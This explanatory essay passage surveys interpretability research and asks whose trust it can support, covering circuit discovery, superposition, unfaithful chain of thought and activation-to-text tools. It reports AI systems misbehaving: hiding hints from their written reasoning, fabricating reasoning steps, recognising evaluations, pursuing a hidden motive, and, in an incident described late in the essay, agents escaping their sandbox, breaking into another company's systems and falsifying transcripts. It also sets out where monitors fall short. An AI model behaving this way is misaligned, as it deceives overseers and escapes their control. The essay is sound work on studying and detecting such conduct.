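Feature attributions explain a network's output in terms of its inputs. Some researchers instead look inside the network for a *circuit*, a small part that carries out a particular behaviour. This approach might give more stable results, since everyone is examining the same weights. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the key to", where the right answer is "Anna".

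Finding a circuit involves many choices, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only options from published implementations, and ran 15,840 combinations. Just under half (7,561) produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Each statement listed the layers that mattered most and described how widely the circuit was spread.

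| Pairs of analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs that measured effects in the same way | 59.4% |
| Pairs with circuits of the same size, comparing only the layers named | 27.1% |

The analyses most often attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers (41%), followed by late layers (28%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

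The 73% figure overstates how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens. Some circuits had 10 connections and others 10,000, and two analysts who had agreed on a size would disagree far less often. Random circuits of the same size produced different statements more often than the discovered ones did, so the analyses had found something real. Mahale also weighted all the combinations equally, although experts may have good reasons to prefer some of them. Still, a regulator could hardly accept evidence that leads the two analysts in one pair out of four to different parts of the network.

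Mahale planned the analysis and set the thresholds in advance, so he is unlikely to have chosen them to get a dramatic result. But he studied only one small model on one task. He plans to repeat the study on a second small model, and nobody knows whether circuits in today's far larger models are more or less stable.

### Explanations as leads

Günther and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can still serve as rough guides for exploring data or debugging a model, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. A developer who sees a saliency map highlight the metal token on a chest X-ray can cover the token and run the network again. If the diagnosis changes, the network was using the token as a shortcut. A false lead wastes only a few minutes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model.

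A refused applicant usually has one explanation and no access to the network, so she can't check whether the explanation is true to it.

### Adding what the explanation leaves out

The positive theorems suggest giving the applicant more information. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative, even for a function whose curvature has no general limit, if it comes with a bound on how much it changes within a stated distance. The bank could tell the applicant that each extra $10,000 of debt lowers her score by five points, *as long as her debts stay between $25,000 and $50,000 and her income stays the same*. This is exactly true of the toy network. From this and her score of −6, she could work out that she needs debts below $28,000.

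Finding such a range is easy with two hidden units and much harder in a large network. Developers could instead train networks whose output changes gradually as the input changes. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested image networks whose output can never change by more than the input does (1-Lipschitz networks). These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Explanations of their predictions also changed less when the researchers retrained a network without the image being explained, and differed more clearly between right and wrong predictions.

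That is encouraging, but a 1-Lipschitz network is limited only in how steep it can be. The function 0.001 × sin(1000x), for example, meets this limit but still curves sharply. By the theorem of Günther and colleagues, a gradient is still uninformative to a person who knows only the limit. A counterfactual does become informative under the limit if the bank also reports the score that the changed application would get. If that score is well above zero, applications close to the changed one must also be approved.

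### What trust can rest on

A person with intrinsic trust in a model expects the sound reasoning she has seen to carry over to other cases. The theorems undermine that expectation, because a SHAP score can be correct for one patient while the network treats the next patient in a way that nobody would accept. A doctor who trusts the network because its explanations look sensible can only assume that it behaves similarly in other cases. She will probably not notice if she is wrong, since people are poor at detecting a misleading explanation from its appearance.

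Many networks probably do give similar results for similar patients, and a hospital can test whether its own does by making small changes to real records and running the network again. If it does, the doctor would have better grounds for trust, but mostly because of the tests. The explanation would still have been useful for suggesting which changes to try.

A person who wants to challenge a decision about herself doesn't need to know how the network treats other applicants, because a typing error in her recorded debts matters either way. But SHAP scores of −3 and −8 would not reveal such an error unless the bank also showed her the inputs and the reference case used to calculate them.

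## How far can researchers read the inside of language models?

The developers of a language model can record every number it computes, so they don't have to rely on methods like SHAP. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers what the network is doing, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program whose source code was lost. If they succeed, the opacity will turn out to have been only a gap in knowledge, but if success is impossible, large networks are essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense, and people will need other grounds for deciding whether to trust them.

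### Finding concepts in the numbers

A single unit in a language model rarely stands for anything people have a word for, and it may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have units, so the concepts have to share, which they call superposition. Two internal numbers could record three concepts like this:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
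|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A first number of −0.5 could mean taxes or rain, so researchers can't interpret each number on its own. The arrangement works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. In a text about both taxes and rain, the two pairs of numbers would add up to (−1, 0), which matches none of the three concepts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to undo this sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the output.

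When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the replacement model, the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". The original model therefore uses the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside this path.

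### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers used the same method to see how Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other handles only the last digits. It has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

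The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that they had found a working part of the model and labelled it correctly.

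The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the features that produced 95 were the same ones as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing it during training.

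A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can therefore be fluent and sensible but false. The mismatch is harmless here because the answer is right and anyone can check it. It would matter more if a bank's language model rejected an applicant and then generated a plausible reason that had played no part in the decision.

The addition example is also evidence that language models are not completely opaque, since people can now follow a calculation that nobody designed. But it is one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they saw a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their replacement model leaves errors that nobody can interpret, and it does not show how the original selects which earlier words to use. Understanding a single prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work. Other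 researchers might also identify a different circuit for the same behaviour, as Mahale found with GPT-2.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection would find it a quarter of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to:

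(0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

An inspection that would find the mechanism 95% of the time would bring the chance down to about 0.6%.

### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is much easier to read than features, and it often improves the answer. But the model produces this text too, so it may describe how the model reached its answer no more accurately than Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1 did.

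Anthropic researchers compared a language model's written reasoning with its internal computation. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal features matched the steps it wrote down. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

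In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

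Both models are now well out of date, and the test may have understated how useful written reasoning was. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written notes to carry out a long plan, and a monitor could read those notes.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes a weaker defence as models do more steps internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

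The reasoning that models write out is still worth reading. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. But he also reports METR's finding that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

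### Turning internal activity into text

A method that reads the model's internal numbers directly doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that produces ordinary text. An activation is the list of numbers inside a model at one point in its processing of a text. The method uses three copies of the same language model:

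1. The first copy reads a text, and researchers record its activation at one word.
2. The second copy receives only that activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The third copy receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts the second and third copies to make the reproduction closer to the original.

If the third copy can rebuild the activation from the paragraphs, they must contain much of the information that was in it. The researchers score this as:

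1 − (average squared error of the reproduction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reproduction has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The Claude versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still leaves out a fair amount of the information.

This training doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. The second and third copies could have developed a private code, for example by using the order of the sentences to carry information that people would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reproductions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

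The researchers also edited the text produced from the model's activations to see whether its behaviour would change to match. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the text from its activations did. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted both versions back into activations and shifted the model's activation by the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit, which replaced a rabbit with a mouse in the plan for a rhyme, worked only about half the time.

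The best support for these readings comes from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The text generated from its activations repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

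However, the text often contains false details. For the rabbit poem, it included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several words in a row. But they could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, which can be checked against that text. The claims that matter for trust are about the model's thinking, and nobody has a record of that to check them against.

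### Signs that a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness makes it hard to rely on good test results, and models don't always write down that they suspect a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the text from Opus 4.6's activations referred to one:

| What the model was doing | Signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| A test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding | 16% |
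| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations with users | Less than 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never put such a suspicion into words.

The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of those points did. This makes false alarms a concern, because an error at one point in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low figure for real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that, at least in ordinary chat. When the researchers rewrote some tests to make them more realistic, the measured awareness fell, as it should if the method works.

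Anthropic also tried the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which showed up in odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other tools. That is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, so it can't be relied on to rule out hidden motives in a model.

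The amount of computation is another limit. The method generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads, too many to cover the whole of a long transcript. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Once researchers have computed gradients averaged over many positions in text, each reading takes one simple calculation per layer. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes even narrower tools called probes, small detectors that the company trained to recognise the internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task. Probes can do this while the model is working.

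### Why two leading teams changed their aims

Tools like these don't aim to explain everything a network does. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Most existing methods struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length, which are the ones people worry about most. The approximations that researchers use in place of the original network had persistent errors. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers switch off a part, which hides what that part was doing.

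Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and for another about talking to a real user. They subtracted one from the other and used the difference to suppress the model's recognition of tests. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%.

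In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda stresses that this was simple and that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it. The 8% figure is somewhat uncertain because interfering with a model's activations can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues say that ruling these out is a core difficulty. But the 0% figure was clearly misleading, and the researchers discovered that without understanding most of the model.

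The team's own experience supported this. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, and kept improving their technical scores without learning whether the tools were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, simpler methods did better if people already knew which concept they were looking for. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, as Caruana's graphs had done with the chest-pain pattern.

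Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Recent reasons for the change include the decline in written reasoning and incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators wanted to know what had caused those actions, and a complete theory developed later would not help them.

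Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that turn activations into text. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI would soon be too powerful, and too central to the economy and national security, for people to remain ignorant of how it works. He described a race between interpretability and the growth of AI's abilities, and imagined something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Lindsey's statement suggests that, with a few weeks left, the company has not reached that goal.

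The new aims are consistent with Amodei's argument for urgency and partly follow from it. If powerful models are arriving now, a rough tool this year may prevent more harm than a complete account in ten years. But the new aims give up, at least for now, much of the assurance he wanted.

### The case for still seeking full understanding

Researchers would need a nearly complete understanding of a model to rule out a hidden danger, because a partial reading could miss it. Nanda and colleagues accept that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time, and call it "one bet among several".

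Some researchers still hope to read a network as people read a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes this hope. One obstacle is that superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In the table of three concepts, dogs and taxes have overlapping numbers, so a weight that responds to one will also respond slightly to the other, even if no text ever mentions both. Someone reading the weights would see a connection that does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues are trying to identify such connections so they can remove them and leave only the real circuits. Their model has only one layer, though, and nobody knows whether the approach would work on a commercial model.

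A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that asking for results within ten years could steer people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic, thinks the disappointment was foreseeable and that the field had put too much into one approach for years.

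*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that tools which turn activations into text provide neither understanding nor reliable results, because people can't trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may be made up. The paper is right about tracing, so these tools do not make a network transparent. But its criticism of their reliability understates how useful they are, since a tool that produced many false details still led researchers to the faulty training data.

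The theory of learning that Simon and colleagues hope for would not settle how far researchers can read models, because it leaves the meaning of a network's features to interpretability research. Present evidence suggests that models are opaque partly because researchers don't yet know enough about them. Researchers have worked out some small calculations inside models, and nobody has shown that they can't go further. But models are also changing quickly, and someone deciding whether to trust one this year can't count on a method that may arrive later.

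### Whose trust a partial reading supports

Developers get the most from these tools because they have the weights and the training data and can repeat experiments. This lets them treat a reading as a lead and check it in other ways. The researchers who investigated the Russian answers, for example, didn't have to trust the text from the activations, because they could check the training data. A developer who has corrected a fault this way has good reason to trust the model more on that kind of question, though not in general.

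Trusting the text is somewhat circular, because the second and third copies of the language model, which interpret the first, are as opaque as it is. Nobody can follow how the second copy turns an activation into a sentence, so people can judge it only by its record in cases where they know the answer, which is the kind of evidence reliabilists recommend. That record gives people extrinsic trust in the second copy, and whatever they come to believe about the model's reasoning depends on that trust.

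Outside auditors are in a weaker position. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry points out that they could not question the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations. To do better, auditors would need developers to preserve a model after an incident and let outsiders run their own tools on it. If auditors have to use the developer's readings, they must trust its choice of tool and of what to report.

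Users get almost nothing directly from interpretability tools. A patient or a loan applicant usually sees the answer and perhaps some written reasoning, which may leave out what decided the outcome. Someone who asks a chatbot to add 36 and 59 can confirm that the answer is 95, but can't check the chatbot's claim that it carried the 1. Giving users the text from the activations could make things worse, because it reads like an explanation and they can't tell its true themes from its false details. They can benefit if developers and auditors use these tools well, but then they are trusting those people, much as von Eschenbach's patient trusts the doctor and the technician.
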